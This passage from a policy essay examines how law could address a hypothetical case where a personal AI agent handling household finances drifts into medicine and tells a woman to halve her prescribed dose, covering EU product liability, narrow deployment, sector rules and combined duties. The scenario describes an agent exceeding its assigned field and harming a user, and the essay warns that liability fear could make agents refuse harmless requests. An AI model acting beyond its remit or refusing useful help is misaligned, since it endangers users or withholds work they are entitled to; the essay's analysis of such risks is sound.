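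The main advantage of liability is that an injured person does not have to show that the agent entered a regulated field. Liability also gives the supplier a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. Of the approaches here, it is the most directly aimed at compensating the injured person.

The EU is about to make such claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show a defect, an injury and a link between them, but does not have to prove that the company was careless. If the technology makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. Lawyers may dispute which rules apply to Dots, which OpenAI opened to European subscribers a week before the cutoff.

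The Court of Justice's ruling in *Krone* (2021) could still make it harder for the woman to win compensation. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes mere information from its definition of a product, so an agent's supplier could argue that a suggested dose is mere information. The stronger argument is probably that the defect lies in the software, which read the woman's letters and produced advice for her, but no court has yet applied the new directive to an agent.

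O'Keefe and colleagues warn that harm from AI agents may be hard to detect, that its cause may be hard to prove, and that the company may be unable to pay. All three problems could arise in the woman's case. She might not connect her hospital stay with a conversation from two months earlier, her illness might have worsened anyway, and the company, if it were a start-up, might have gone bankrupt by the time she sued. Compulsory insurance would solve only the problem of payment.

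### Keeping the agent within limits

The most direct way to prevent the wrong dose would be to keep the agent out of medicine. One of the two paths Faroldi describes for regulating agents is to deploy them only in settings narrow enough for an evaluator to assess. Examples are a coding agent in an isolated test environment and a medical assistant that follows a fixed protocol. UpDoc, which works within a clinician's instructions, shows that such narrow deployment is possible for insulin.

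Faroldi suggests two ways to measure the risk of such an agent. An evaluator could calculate the expected gap between the agent's performance and that of an ideal agent in the same setting, or write down constraints, estimate how likely the agent is to break each one, and add up the probabilities. Suppose an agent that sorts bank statements moves money without permission in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and shares private data in 3. The expected number of violations is 0.0001 + 0.0003 = 0.0004 per task, or 400 per million tasks. A regulator could set a maximum for this rate.

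This calculation needs a representative sample of the tasks the agent will face. An evaluator can collect bank statements, but nobody has such a sample of everything people might ask a general-purpose agent to do. Even "household finances" is too broad a category, since the agent went from bank statements to medicine within it. Tighter limits would make the agent safer but would also remove much of its usefulness.

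For more general agents, Faroldi therefore proposes the other path, addressing legal and ethical norms to the agent itself, as in *Law-Following AI*, and regards the two paths as complementary. For the next few years, limiting the fields an agent can work in seems better wherever a mistake could cause serious injury, because a supplier can test whether an agent stays out of a field more easily than whether it follows the law.

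### The case for keeping sector rules

Every alternative to regulating the use still depends on medical expertise. A developer testing a model for dangerous advice needs correct answers to compare against, a court needs expert evidence, and an agent required to take reasonable care must be able to identify when care is necessary. Halving a dose of hay fever medicine may only make someone sneeze, but halving a dose of epilepsy medicine could cause a seizure. A general rule against unsafe advice would not make that distinction, so medical regulators and clinicians would still have to make it.

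Coglianese and Crum conclude that regulation of AI with many functions cannot take a single form or come from a single law or lawmaker. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that regulation has to vary because the problems vary. These arguments count against a single AI regulator at least as much as against a single type of rule.

Sector rules based on an activity also apply whatever the technology or the size of the business, so lawmakers do not have to define an agent or a frontier model first. Other sector rules bind the lender, doctor or pharmacist the agent deals with, so a lender still has to assess a loan application that an agent wrote badly. This protection is weakest for the dose, because the woman can take half a tablet at home without involving anyone else.

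Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise rules based on use for placing heavy burdens on ordinary businesses. Their main example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could affect someone's access to jobs or services. They fear it would have covered a small company that advertised a job on social media. This is a fair criticism of HB 1709, which dealt broadly with AI decisions in many fields, but it is less persuasive against the FDA's rules on insulin calculators, which affect far fewer companies and address a known danger.

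Sector law could also close the gap in the dose case. A legislature could make it a regulated activity to recommend, by way of business, that a particular patient change a prescribed dose. The supplier's stated purpose would then not affect whether the rule applied, just as a credit broker's marketing does not. The definition would have to exclude explaining a doctor's instructions or telling a patient to ask about a dose. This would close the gap more directly than any duty on frontier developers, although the health regulator would still have to find violations.

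Coglianese (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning*, defends specialised agencies but argues that they need more expertise in data science, more flexible methods and perhaps machine-learning tools of their own. One flexible method is management-based regulation, in which a regulator requires each company to plan for its own risks. But even a well-staffed health regulator may not know that a company selling help with bills has begun to give medical advice.

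### Combining the approaches

General rules that apply across sectors could give sector regulators the information they need by requiring the supplier to identify itself, test its agent and keep evidence. The sector regulator would still decide what counts as dangerous advice. The table shows how this combination might work in the dose example.

| Duty | Who would have it | What it would contribute |
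|---|---|---|
| Register each agent | Supplier | The health regulator would know which company to contact |
| Test long household tasks before release | Supplier, with the model developer's help | Tests might show that the agent economises on medicine |
| Set limits on dose advice | Health regulator | The supplier would know what to block or send to a clinician |
| Record changes of field | Supplier | An investigator could see how the agent reached the medical letters |
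| Report injuries to the relevant sector regulator | Supplier | The regulator could notice the same mistake in several patients |
| Carry insurance | Supplier | The woman could recover money even if the company failed |

Testing and limits could prevent the harm, with runtime checks to enforce the limits. The records and reports would help a regulator detect it, and insurance would help pay for it. Sector regulators could do their work without becoming experts on every model, and an AI regulator wouldn't need expertise in fields such as medicine.

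The supplier should have most of these duties because it chooses the agent's tools and deals with the user. If only the model developer had them, a start-up could add a mailbox and a pharmacy account without testing the result. But the supplier might be unable to find or correct a fault in a model it rents, so the developer should have to share known limitations and investigate reported faults. The AI Act already requires general-purpose model providers to give system providers some of this information.

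Such a system would be expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that compliance costs can discourage companies from using AI and leave decisions about it to senior management. A large developer could spread the cost of testing over millions of subscribers, but a small supplier could not. Legislators could require registration and injury reports from everyone, but independent audits only from companies that have many users or whose agents can do serious harm. Exempting small companies completely would leave their users with the least protection.

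Having several companies behind one agent could also make each of them less careful. The model developer might assume that the supplier will block medical advice, while the supplier assumes that the model will refuse to give it. One solution is to make the supplier liable to the injured user for the whole agent, and let it recover money from the developer if the fault was in the model.

More duties would also make rules more likely to conflict, as with record-keeping. Fear of liability could lead suppliers to block harmless questions, so regulators should measure how often agents refuse useful help as well as how often they give dangerous advice.

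The frontier laws already require developers to report incidents. A state legislature could start by also requiring all suppliers of personal agents to tell the health regulator when they learn that an agent's medical advice has injured someone. The first report would be too late to help that patient, but it could lead the supplier to change the agent before it gave others the same advice.
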